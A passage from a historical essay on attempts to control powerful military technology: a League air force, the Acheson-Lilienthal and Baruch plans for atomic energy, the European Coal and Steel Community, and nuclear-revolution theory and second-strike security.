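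Two cases fit the theory more closely. The Dutch army surrendered in May 1940 within hours of the bombing of Rotterdam, though German troops were already deep inside the country. Japan surrendered in August 1945 before any invasion of its main islands. By then it had suffered a naval blockade, fire raids on its cities, two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war, and historians still dispute which of these mattered most.

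This record weakens the case for the campaigners' remedy as well as for their fears. McDougall's small force could have kept the peace only if bombers could defeat a nation quickly. Germany conquered France in 1940 with tanks and infantry as well as aircraft, and a thousand League fighters would probably not have stopped it. Davies's insistence on armies and navies now looks wiser. But it would have been much harder to persuade governments to accept a League army able to beat Germany than a few squadrons in Sweden and Spain.

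### The revival of 1944

Allied success in the air revived the idea of an international air force. At Dumbarton Oaks in Washington in 1944, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China included one in their blueprint for the United Nations, and the proposal became Article 45 of the UN Charter. Under that article, members are to keep national air force contingents ready for combined action, which is much closer to Cecil's earmarked aircraft of 1922 than to McDougall's single force. The Security Council would decide when to use them. The great powers could accept this because each of the five permanent members has a veto and could block any use of the force against itself. Even so, they could not agree on what each should contribute, and no UN air force was ever created (Zaidi, 2021, *Technological Internationalism*).

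The Chicago Convention of December 1944 dealt separately with civil aviation. It begins by recognizing that every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. The convention set up an international body for technical standards but left airlines and airports under national control.

### The supporters' national interests

Waqar Zaidi, a historian of technology, has shown that people who wanted to internationalize aviation often also had their own country's interests in mind. In the introduction to *Technological Internationalism and World Order*, Zaidi argues that domestic politics, the balance of power and the state of each country's aviation industry all shaped the proposals. The chapter *The Shape of Things to Come* (2021) argues that British plans of the 1930s reflected pride in British air power as well as fear of German bombers. *Air Power for a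 United Nations* describes wartime supporters including an American lobby that wanted peacekeeping work for an enlarged aircraft industry, and British planners who hoped to police the world jointly with the United States.

The evidence is strongest for civil aviation, where British and American ideas of internationalism matched each country's commercial position. *Wings for Peace* describes how British supporters wanted a powerful international body, which would also have held back American airlines. Most American internationalists, whose country's industry was far ahead, wanted minimal regulation and freedom of the air.

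The case that national advantage was the main motive is weaker for the 1930s, because the British government should then have been the plan's keenest supporter, and it was one of the least keen. Holman finds that enthusiasm rose and fell with fear of the knock-out blow and faith in international institutions. Such a plan can survive mixed motives, since no government joins an authority that offers it nothing. It runs into trouble when outsiders conclude that the authority really serves one country or a small group of countries. They had some grounds for thinking so, since Clement Attlee, then deputy leader of the Labour Party, suggested in 1934 that the force could take over the RAF's work of "preserving order in unquiet areas on the borders of civilisation".

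### Anarchy or the crisis of the 1930s

The plan for a League air force was in trouble long before the talks ended. Hitler's government explains the timing, because it meant to rearm and would not have accepted any design for such a force. But governments had already let two treaties to strengthen the League fail, in 1923 and 1924, and Spaight cited both as proof that no nation would let the League decide questions of war and peace. The main objections to the Tardieu plan date from February 1932, a year before Hitler took office. In 1944 and 1945, with Germany beaten or nearly so, the victors still kept their aircraft under national command. The question of who would give the orders caused difficulty each time, which suggests that anarchy, the lack of any authority above states, was a greater obstacle than the particular circumstances of the 1930s.

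However, anarchy did not work quite as realists usually describe. If fear were the main obstacle to giving up weapons, France should have offered the least, because it had the most to fear from Germany. It offered the most, though the offer also suited it, because a League force would have guarded the frontiers of 1919. Britain and the United States, which were protected by sea, offered the least, mainly because they did not want to commit themselves to fighting over other countries' borders and nobody could make them.

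No such plan has been tested among great powers that had no serious quarrel. The closest case was the calm after Locarno in the late 1920s, when the detailed schemes still came from private authors rather than governments. When governments took up the idea again, the Cold War was close, and in August 1945 the campaigners turned from aircraft to atomic energy.

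## The attempt to put atomic energy under international control, 1944–1949

Scientists who knew about the atomic bomb began to think about controlling it more than a year before Hiroshima. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and President Franklin Roosevelt that August. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and to open talks on joint control of atomic energy, because he expected an arms race after the war. Bohr wanted a full exchange of scientific information and some guarantee of common security, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that he did not explain how anyone would check that states were complying. Bohr believed he had impressed Roosevelt, who in fact saw him mainly as a possible security risk.

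Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime research, warned Secretary of War Henry Stimson in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. They suggested sharing the basic science, keeping the military and manufacturing details secret, and letting an international organization carry out inspections. In November 1945 Bush developed this into a three-stage plan. A United Nations agency would first spread scientific knowledge. It would then inspect mines and factories while states gradually shared what they knew about production. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only in the last stage.

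Secretary of State James Byrnes took up a version of Bush's plan in December. He had hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union more accommodating, and changed course when it did not. That month the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed in Moscow to set up a UN commission on atomic energy.

### An authority that would own the mines

Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare the American position. Acheson's committee gave the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. They included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. The consultants had expected to list options without recommending any, but after seven weeks they agreed on a single plan, which Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) set out in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*,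 usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

The consultants started from the weakness of inspection. A treaty might let every state run reactors for electricity but forbid using their plutonium in bombs. Because a reactor makes plutonium whatever its owner intends, inspectors would see much the same plant whether or not the government meant to cheat. Each government would also know that the others could cheat, which would tempt it to cheat first. Campaigners for an international air force had faced a similar problem with airliners.

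*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (text on Atomic Archive) proposed taking the dangerous activities away from states. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant that made material suitable for bombs. Inspectors would no longer have to judge a government's intentions, because opening a uranium mine would itself be a violation, whatever the government said the ore was for. The report calls this a "red light".

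States could still do research and run power stations under licence. The authority would supply them with fuel that its scientists had "denatured" by mixing in another form of the same element to make it useless for explosives. The authority would also do its own research, including on weapons, because its staff would not recognize a new way of cheating if they knew less than the people they were watching. It would spread its plants among many countries so that, if the arrangement collapsed, no state would start a new arms race far ahead.

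Two of the consultants' technical assumptions were wrong. Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, and a number of scientists soon objected that denaturing offered much less safety than the consultants had suggested, and later experience has supported them. The consultants also assumed, based on what geologists then knew, that uranium occurred in only a few rich deposits. By the 1950s prospectors had found that it was much more abundant, which made control of the mines unworkable, according to Summerscales (2026) in *The Race to Nonproliferation*. An authority set up in 1947 would therefore have had to rely increasingly on the kind of inspection its designers distrusted.

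The consultants left the timetable for the transition to negotiation, but they said that control of raw materials had to come first. They reassured American readers that the existing plants would remain on American soil throughout the transition, so that if the plan broke down the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons" (Atomic Archive, section on the transition). Acheson's committee added in its covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. It estimated that the first disclosures of information might save a well-equipped rival up to one year of a five-year effort.

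### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report. In his speech to the UN commission on 14 June 1946, printed as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the international authority but changed the conditions attached to it. He also reduced its role in mining and refining, leaving more to private industry.

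The biggest change was the addition of punishment, which the consultants had deliberately left out. Baruch demanded penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants, and insisted that no state be able to use its Security Council veto to escape them. He argued that there would be no time for debate, since a government that seized a plant might build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

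Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, all thought the veto was a distraction. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real penalty would be war, and the other states could go to war without the Security Council's permission. The veto mattered to the Soviet Union because the United States and its allies had a majority in the council, and the veto was Moscow's main protection there. Baruch had therefore made a central demand that would add little to American security and that Moscow was almost certain to refuse.

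Baruch also specified that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the control system was working and the punishments were in place. Zaidi and Dafoe describe an early survey of Soviet uranium as another of Baruch's changes, though the consultants had also wanted the authority to begin with raw materials. The order of steps in the two American plans was more similar than their reputations suggest.

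### Who should disarm first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. States would sign a treaty banning atomic weapons, destroy all stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. Two committees would discuss the exchange of scientific information and the prevention of harmful uses. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a N.Z. Press Association report, quotes Gromyko telling reporters that the veto should stay "in any circumstances". Only the United States had any stocks to destroy, and the plan had no way to detect whether anybody else was building a bomb.

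American officials feared what would happen if they gave up their bombs while Stalin secretly continued to develop his own. The United States was also demobilizing fast, and they believed that without the bomb nothing could stop the Soviet army in Europe. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, gives this as the reason Washington would not surrender its deterrent before adequate controls were in place.

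Wallace explained the Soviet fear to Truman in July 1946. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to show both at the start, after which the United States would decide whether to continue the game. Inspectors would also learn where the mines and laboratories were, and the United States would still have the bombs to destroy them. Theorists call this a commitment problem. Both sides might gain from a deal, but one cannot trust the other to keep it once the first steps have made the other stronger.

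The security dilemma made inspection hard to agree on, whatever the order of the steps. To reassure Washington, inspectors would have needed to go everywhere in the Soviet Union, but their reports would have given American planners the target list they badly lacked. Gromyko complained in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and said that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control (N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*).

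Both governments continued their atomic programs while they negotiated. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific that July. The Soviet Union started its first reactor on 25 December, a few days before the UN commission voted ten to none to approve a report based on Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

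The arguments had barely changed eighteen months later. In June 1948 Gromyko told the Security Council that control was meaningless unless states first prohibited the weapons, because "before you control anything you must decide for what purpose" (UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948)). The commission had already reported a deadlock, and the talks stopped in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet bomb test.

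This resembles a security dilemma, but there is little evidence that both governments preferred mutual disarmament to an arms race, as they would in a pure case. Truman seems to have been interested in early 1946 and to have lost interest by the middle of the year. Baruch came to think that the United States could insist on its own terms because "we've got it and they haven't" (quoted in Williams 2005, *The Quick and the Dead*). Historians generally think that the Soviet government put forward Gromyko's plan for propaganda and did not expect the United States to accept it. The quarrel over sequence would have been hard to settle even if both governments had been sincere, and it gave them a respectable reason to refuse.

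### Could it have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes, any of which might have been enough. Any sequence of steps toward international control would have favoured one side or the other. Stalin would have seen any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States as a threat to his rule. Most Americans in power were at best lukewarm, because they expected their country to stay ahead for many years. The two countries were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany, Iran and Turkey, and the discovery of Soviet spies in early 1946 turned American opinion against sharing anything. Zaidi and Dafoe think better-informed policymaking would probably not have rescued the plan.

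They also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock might have changed the result, and they suggest learning more from how officials reasoned than from the failure of the talks. This warning is slightly at odds with the claim that failure had several sufficient causes, since removing one of them should then have made no difference. But the shocks they have in mind are large. For example, one historian has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

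Some contemporaries thought a different American approach might have worked. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation for the failure of international control, but he also criticized American leaders for relying on UN forums instead of dealing with Moscow at the highest level. Stimson had proposed such a direct approach in September 1945. The Soviet Union would refrain from developing the bomb in return for an American and British promise not to use theirs and to share the peaceful applications. The proposal had no safeguards, and some cabinet members thought Stimson wanted to give the Soviet Union the bomb. In *The Baruch Plan*, written for Congress, Wu (1972) criticized American negotiators for relying too heavily on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to Soviet requirements.

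Soviet archives offer some evidence that Moscow could change its position. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, describes cables from Stalin's personal papers. In October 1946 Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, wrote to his superiors that the Soviet position was weak because the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November he approved a proposal by Molotov, his foreign minister, for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. He specified that control of atomic energy, unlike control of other arms, should be permanent.

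Holloway does not see this as a missed opportunity. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he wanted to deny the United States any political gain from being the only country with one. A reasonable-sounding alternative to Baruch's plan served that purpose. It would also have left punishment to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his.

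This is good evidence that a better offer in 1946 would have failed. It is weaker evidence about 1944, because the documents Holloway describes date mostly from the last months of 1946 and the Soviet crash programme began only after Hiroshima. Following Bohr's advice would have carried little risk, since Soviet spies had already told Stalin about the American project, and openness between allies might have reduced the mistrust that followed. But Bohr had no plan for verification, and Stalin firmly opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Earlier talks might have made the two countries less hostile without persuading either to give up the bomb.

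### The American monopoly

From August 1945 to August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. If a lead in one weapon could give a state lasting dominance over its rival, the American lead should have done so in those years.

The American lead in atomic weapons was much smaller than most people believed. In January 1946 a group of American war planners assumed the country had 196 bombs when it had about seven. It had 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. Secrecy was so strict that General Curtis LeMay complained the air force could not plan how to deliver the bombs, and Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him the number in 1947. The military also had trouble assembling the bombs, lacked aircraft to carry them, and did not know where many important Soviet targets were.

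Fifty bombs could have killed a great many people, but they could not have stopped the Soviet army or secured the occupation of the country. The Soviet Union still had about 175 divisions after it demobilized, and American planners expected that in a general war these would overrun much of Europe and parts of Asia and hold them for at least a year. Germany had endured years of heavy bombing without surrendering, so nobody could be sure that a few dozen atomic bombs would make Stalin give in.

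The monopoly gave the United States little control over Soviet behaviour. Communist governments took full power in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Hungary during these four years, and in 1948 Stalin blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. No one could credibly threaten to destroy Moscow over a change of government in Prague, and Wu judges that the bomb's "very potency made it an unusable weapon" for influencing these changes.

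The bomb may have prevented a worse conflict. Soviet forces did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied Berlin, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without having driven the Western powers out. Fear of American bombers could explain both facts, but so could a Soviet desire to avoid another war in any case, which was the prevailing view among American military leaders in the late 1940s.

The monopoly made the Soviet Union try harder to catch up. Stalin decided to copy the American method of making a bomb. Soviet spies supplied information from inside the Manhattan Project, and the secret police translated and printed 30,000 copies of the Smyth Report, an official American account of the project that Groves had agreed to publish. In 1947 the Soviet air force displayed a heavy bomber copied from the American B-29. Groves tried to keep uranium out of Soviet hands, and claimed in December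 1945 that the United States and its partners controlled 97 per cent of the world's output, but Soviet prospectors found enough elsewhere.

### Why nobody issued an ultimatum

Several prominent people, including the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, argued for using force before the American nuclear monopoly ended. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed telling Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its nuclear plants. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had long opposed wars, argued for threatening war to bring about a lasting peace. According to someone who heard one of his speeches, he reasoned that two nuclear-armed superpowers would sooner or later fight a war far worse than either world war, so the United States should attack while the Soviet Union had no bomb.

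Russell's conclusion depends on his prediction that such a war was almost certain. The superpowers never fought it, though nobody could have known that in 1948. An attack would have killed millions of people immediately to prevent a war that might not happen. Zaidi and Dafoe very roughly estimate the deaths at millions of Soviet citizens, hundreds of thousands or more among America's allies, and tens of thousands of American soldiers.

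Truman's government had several reasons not to launch a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. The public was tired of war and wanted the troops home. Some officials thought that an unprovoked attack was contrary to American principles. Many believed that they could contain the Soviet Union with alliances and economic aid to Europe. Even strikes limited to nuclear plants would probably have led to a general war, and the air force had so few bombs and so little intelligence that it might have missed the plants.

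Overconfidence mattered too. Groves usually estimated that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and one American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Many officials were so sure of their lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. People who expected to stay ahead for a decade had no urgent reason to attack and saw little need to trade the monopoly away while it was still worth something.

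The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. Public support for preventive war grew noticeably only after the test. In February 1950 *Newsweek* reported that members of Congress were starting to discuss the idea, which had been almost forbidden.

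## The European Coal and Steel Community and the end of Franco-German rivalry

France and Germany fought each other in 1870, 1914 and 1940, and spent much of the time between these wars preparing for the next one. Their rivalry has since ended. Plans to put aircraft and atomic energy under international control had failed, but in 1951 the two countries agreed to put coal and steel, the industries most armaments depended on, under a common authority.

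The case can show how the rivalry between France and Germany ended while each kept its own government and army, and how much pooling their coal and steel industries contributed. It cannot show how a new invention affects a rivalry, because both countries had already produced coal and steel on a large scale for generations.

### From holding Germany down to binding it

French leaders first tried to keep Germany weak. The economic planner Jean Monnet's plan of March 1946 called for the Allies to limit German steel output and increase German coal deliveries to France by 20 million tons a year. American policy defeated the plan. In 1947 the United States wanted more German steel to strengthen Europe's defences, and it made French consent a condition of Marshall Aid, its programme of economic help. An international body supervised the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, but by 1949 the United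 States clearly meant to create a West German state largely free of such controls.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier (2005), in *European Integration as a Solution to War*, treat France's difficulty as a commitment problem. France was stronger than Germany but expected to lose its lead. It could not rely on a German promise not to abuse its strength later, and the Americans would not let France prevent Germany's recovery. The remaining option was what they call institutional binding. Germany, while still weak, would join an organization in which voting shares stayed fixed as members grew stronger, the benefits depended on staying in, and leaving was costly.

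West Germany had good reason to accept because the Allies already limited its steel industry. It gave up no control that it still had, and it could expect the limits to be lifted. France could keep the existing controls until the new authority was working. Neither side had to make itself vulnerable by acting first, as the Soviet Union would have had to under the Baruch Plan.

### What Schuman promised

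Monnet began drafting a new plan in mid-April 1950, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, announced it on 9 May. The European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950* proposed to place all French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority, which other European countries could join. The Authority's decisions would bind governments. Coal and steel would cross borders free of customs duty, and French and German buyers would get them on the same terms. Schuman called this a first step towards a European federation, and said it would make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible".

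The last claim was too strong. The mines and mills would stay where they were, and the High Authority would have no troops, so a government determined to go to war could seize the plants on its own soil.

Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, recalled in *Mémoires* (Adenauer, 1965) a handwritten personal letter in which Schuman told him that the pool's purpose was political, not economic. Schuman wrote that the French still feared a recovered Germany would attack them. He argued that rearmament always showed first in rising output of coal, iron and steel, so an organization that let each country detect the first signs would greatly calm French opinion. Adenauer accepted at once. The evidence for this argument is Adenauer's account of the handwritten letter, since Schuman's official letter to him, printed as Schuman (1950), *Letter from Robert Schuman to Konrad Adenauer*, does not mention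 rearmament.

### What the High Authority could do

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Treaty of Paris on 18 April 1951. The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (CVCE, 1951) gave the High Authority nine members, at most two from any one country. They served for six years, decided by majority, and could not take instructions from a government or hold any interest in a coal or steel business.

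Their powers over companies were considerable:

- They could demand information from any coal or steel firm and send officials to check it, with the same rights as the country's own tax inspectors. A firm that lied or refused faced a fine of up to 1 per cent of its annual turnover, and daily penalties on top.
- They could require firms to submit their investment plans in advance, and could stop a firm from using outside money for a plan that depended on illegal subsidies.
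- They could tax coal and steel production, normally at no more than 1 per cent of its value, so they did not depend on governments for money.
- They could ban cartels, block mergers and break up illegal ones.
- In a slump they could impose production quotas, if the Council, a body of ministers from the member states, agreed. In a serious shortage they could divide supplies among the countries themselves if the ministers failed to agree unanimously.

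If a German government had wanted to build a large tank force in secret, its mills would have needed new furnaces and more coal and ore, and would have had to report the investment and output. Officials from several countries would have seen the figures well before the tanks existed.

Steel production totals were less useful for detecting smaller rearmament programmes. Cars and tanks use the same steel, and the High Authority did not own the mills, so a government could have moved some steel from cars to tanks without changing the totals much. France mostly feared another build-up on the scale of the 1930s, which would have been hard to hide.

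The High Authority had much less power over governments than over firms. If a state broke the rules, the Authority could withhold payments or let the other members retaliate in trade, but only with the support of two-thirds of the Council. If that failed, it could only refer the matter to the Council again.

### Mixed motives and a weak authority

France had economic motives as well as security ones. Its steelmakers needed German coking coal, and *The United States and the Schuman Plan* (2009) presents the Community as the result of familiar political bargaining, in which France was determined to limit the competitive advantages of German heavy industry. But Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier also find the security motive in diaries and private letters, which were not written for the public. A Dutch foreign ministry memorandum welcomed the plan because it would let Europe profit from Germany's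 strength without being threatened by it. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, insisted that control of coal and steel was crucial to national defence, which helps to explain why Britain stayed out.

The plan did not rule out rearmament altogether. Three days after the announcement, the American secretary of state reported a French source's view that once the plan had removed French fears of German aggression, France would have no reason left to oppose German rearmament (Acheson, 1950, *Telegram from Dean Acheson to James E. Webb on the Schuman Plan*).

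The High Authority achieved much less than the treaty allowed. Alter and Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, call it "mainly a paper tiger". The common market opened in 1953 by abolishing tariffs and quotas that nobody was using at the time. France kept controlling steel prices, Italy kept protecting its mills, and West Germany delayed breaking up its industrial combines until the effort was abandoned in 1958. In 1954 the High Authority admitted that most firms were ignoring its pricing rules. When the High Authority asked for emergency powers during a coal glut in 1959, West Germany, France and Italy refused.

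So the High Authority's rules cannot have kept the peace. The Authority was valuable to France at the start, when it made German recovery acceptable to a French public that had opposed it. Nobody tested the Authority's ability to expose secret rearmament, because West Germany soon rearmed openly, with French consent.

### The European army

In September 1950, three months after the Korean War began, the United States asked its allies to accept ten German divisions. This alarmed the French government, which replied in October with a plan for a European Defence Community (EDC). German soldiers would serve in a European army under common command, with no separate German army. Adenauer saw the steel pool and the EDC as first steps toward political union, as he explains in Oikonomia's *Germany and a United Europe*.

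The six governments signed a treaty in May 1952, but on 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly rejected it by 319 votes to 264. The treaty would also have put much of France's own army under the common command, which Communists and Gaullists opposed. Stalin's death in 1953 had made the Soviet threat look less urgent, and Britain would not join. France had proposed the plan to avoid a German national army, but its deputies preferred accepting one to losing their own. West Germany joined NATO in May 1955. It promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and Britain promised to keep troops on the continent.

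The vote limited how far Monnet's method could go. He and Schuman had hoped that pooling one industry would lead to pooling others, and pooling coal and steel did lead to the European Economic Community of 1958, a wider common market with weaker enforcement powers. But the members kept control of their armies, as the great powers had kept control of their aircraft in the 1930s.

### Why the rivalry ended

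In 1957 the political scientist Karl Deutsch and several colleagues called the kind of relationship that France and West Germany were starting to build a "security community". States in a security community no longer plan for war with one another, because their people and leaders confidently expect to settle disputes in other ways. Deutsch thought such communities were easier to achieve when their members stayed independent, like the United States and Canada, than when they merged under one government. France and West Germany stayed independent, and their governments marked the reconciliation with the Élysée Treaty of January 1963, which committed them to regular consultation.

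John Mearsheimer argues in *Back to the Future* (1990) that Western Europe had escaped the effects of anarchy for a time. Under anarchy, states worry about who gains more from a deal, since a partner can turn extra wealth into weapons. In his account, the Soviet threat removed this worry because each Western country wanted its allies to be strong. He adds that the United States acted as the night watchman that states normally lack, since its troops in Germany meant the Germans were not free to attack anybody.

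American protection is probably the most important part of the explanation for the 1950s. France would hardly have accepted German divisions without American ones beside them. But Greece and Turkey, which joined NATO in 1952, had the same protector and faced the same Soviet threat, and they still fought over Cyprus in 1974 and have kept arming against each other. American protection made it safe for France and West Germany to stop competing, but it did not make them want to. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier add that few people in 1950 expected the American guarantee to last, so French leaders had reason to look for another safeguard as well.

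The occupation and division of Germany explain why the 1950s were calm. West Germany had no army until 1955, and its population was not much larger than France's. Some people concluded that Germany had behaved well only because it was not free to behave badly, and reunification in 1990 tested that conclusion. Van Evera, in *Primed for Peace*, described this fear as often thought but rarely stated baldly.

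Trade alone cannot explain much about why the rivalry ended. Western Europe's economies were, by most accounts, less interdependent in the 1950s and 1960s than at the end of the nineteenth century, and that earlier interdependence did not prevent the First World War. Democracy is a better explanation, but it was not sufficient either. France and Germany were both democracies in 1923, when French troops occupied the Ruhr to collect reparations. Mearsheimer adds that a democracy can never be sure that another will stay democratic.

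These causes also depended on one another. Germany's total defeat discredited those who had wanted to dominate Europe, and the occupation let politicians such as Adenauer come to power. American pressure ruled out keeping Germany weak, and American troops made it less risky to try something else. Schuman offered to pool the coal and steel industries only after these changes. The political change had to come before the steel authority, or at least alongside it, and offering the same authority to Hitler in 1935 would have achieved nothing.

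### Mearsheimer's forecast and the record since 1990

In the summer of 1990, as the Cold War was ending, Mearsheimer considered what would happen if Soviet, American and British forces went home and NATO ceased to function. Germany, France, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps Italy would be Europe's major powers. Without a common enemy or an outside power to keep the peace, the countries of Western Europe would begin to fear one another again. He thought the next decades would probably be less violent than 1900–45 but "substantially more prone to violence than the past 45 years". He recommended that Germany acquire nuclear weapons, but that no other state without them do so.

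Half of the condition was met. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and the last Russian troops left Germany in 1994, but American troops stayed, in much smaller numbers, and NATO grew from 16 members to 32. Events have therefore not strictly refuted the forecast, but they count against the reasoning behind it, because Mearsheimer also thought that the United States was likely to abandon the continent once the Soviet threat had gone, and that Germany would probably reject NATO as it stood.

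War returned to Europe, in Yugoslavia from 1991 and in Ukraine from 2014, so Mearsheimer was right to doubt that a general peace was coming. His forecast was less accurate for members of the Western institutions and the countries joining them. He had written that Hungary and Romania, which were quarrelling over the Hungarian minority in Transylvania, might fight. They signed a treaty in 1996, while both were trying to join NATO and the European Union, and are now members of both.

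German reunification was the clearest test of whether the rivalry had ended. It gave Germany about 80 million people to France's 58 million, the kind of shift in power that ought to revive a rivalry, and President François Mitterrand was uneasy about it. But instead of rearming, France pressed for a common European currency, which would bind Germany more tightly, though historians dispute how directly the currency was linked to reunification. Both countries then cut military spending as a share of their economies for most of the next 25 years, under several governments on each side. The rivalry had ended in the sense that they no longer armed and planned against each other, and it did not return after the Soviet threat and the division of Germany had gone. American protection, democracy and the common institutions were all still in place, so it is impossible to tell from this case which of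 them mattered most.

European states have been rearming quickly since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Germany created a €100 billion special military fund that year, and in March 2025 it changed its constitution to exempt most defence spending from its borrowing limits. Its neighbours have mostly welcomed this so far, and Lithuania is hosting a German brigade. France and Germany are both arming against Russia, which shows that two states can end their own rivalry and still take part in a larger one.

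According to *Europe's Next Hegemon* (2026), German rearmament could leave Europe more divided and mistrustful unless Berlin embeds its forces in more deeply integrated European military structures. The EDC had a similar aim, and integration would again require France and the others to give up some control of their own armies. American governments have also been pressing Europeans to take over more of their own defence, so the unmet half of Mearsheimer's condition, an American withdrawal, could still come about.

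## Nuclear stalemate and the arms race that went on

The American monopoly on the bomb ended in August 1949, and within about fifteen years the Soviet Union had enough missiles, bombers and submarines to destroy the United States even after an American attack. Of past technologies, nuclear weapons are the strongest candidate for ending security competition by making war too destructive to fight, as Bloch had hoped the rifle would. The leaders of 1914 could still believe in a quick victory, but that is much harder to believe of a war fought with thousands of hydrogen bombs.

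### The theory of the nuclear revolution

Jervis (1989), in *The meaning of the nuclear revolution*, argued that the possibility of nuclear war had transformed both military strategy and relations between states. Waltz, Glaser and Van Evera made similar arguments. Avey (2023), in *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review of four books that attack the theory, sets out its reasoning, which runs as a chain:

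1. Each side has a secure second strike, so it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack.
2. Neither side can therefore win a nuclear war. Earlier wars also ruined countries, but usually the losers. With nuclear weapons, the side that is winning cannot protect itself either.
3. Security becomes plentiful, because nobody can safely try to conquer such a state. A government defending what it already has also tends to care more than the one trying to take it, so challenges usually fail and crises should be rare.
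4. States can stop competing for the things that used to keep them safe. More missiles do not bring victory, allies do not tip the balance, and a country with intercontinental missiles needs no bases near its enemy. A rival's faster growth is no reason to attack it early.

Waltz took this furthest. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes him as writing that a minimal deterrent "deters as well as a maximal one". In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, Waltz (1990) said that nuclear weapons offered their owners "security at reasonable cost". Very few bombs may be enough to deter. Craig and Amadae (2021) write in *The myth of the nuclear revolution* that Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, told President Eisenhower in 1959 that eight would finish the United Kingdom.

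Many of these scholars were advising governments and did not claim to predict what they would do. Arms races continued despite that advice, which shows that nuclear weapons alone did not end competition, but not that the advice was bad.

### How secure the second strike was

States protect their nuclear weapons by burying them in hardened silos, by hiding them on submarines and trucks, or by building so many that some are bound to survive. Carnegie Endowment's *The Myth of Nuclear Revolution* (2019) summarizes a talk in which the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that all this takes a long time, and that new technology can undo it. Their book divides the Soviet Union's progress into periods:

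| Years | Soviet deterrent | What an American planner had to assume |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–49 | None | No nuclear retaliation |
| 1950–55 | Existential | A few bombs might get through |
| 1956–60 | Minimum | Some weapons could well survive a first strike |
| 1962–64 | Assured retaliation | Some would almost certainly survive |
| 1965–90 | Assured destruction | Enough would survive to destroy the United States |

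During the 1950s, American planners intended to strike first with overwhelming force if the Soviet Union seemed about to attack. Lieber and Press call the small Soviet arsenal of those years "a double-edged sword" because it made an American attack less likely in peacetime, but in a war would have given the Americans a strong reason to destroy it at once. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, worried about America's own forces and warned in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence was "not automatic".

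The arms race continued after 1965, the year Lieber and Press say mutual assured destruction began. The United States invested heavily in counterforce, meaning weapons and plans for destroying the enemy's nuclear forces. From 1970 it deployed missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, so one missile could threaten several Soviet silos. It also made its missiles more accurate and tracked Soviet submarines with listening devices on the sea floor. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which required planners to prepare to fight a nuclear war at several levels, not only to destroy Soviet society.

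Soviet behaviour suggests that Moscow took the threat to its nuclear forces seriously. In the 1980s the Soviet Union put long-range missiles on trucks and trains, kept many of its missile submarines in defended waters near home, and built a system meant to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long concluded in 2017 that Soviet leaders doubted whether the nuclear balance was stable and feared the American lead in counterforce.

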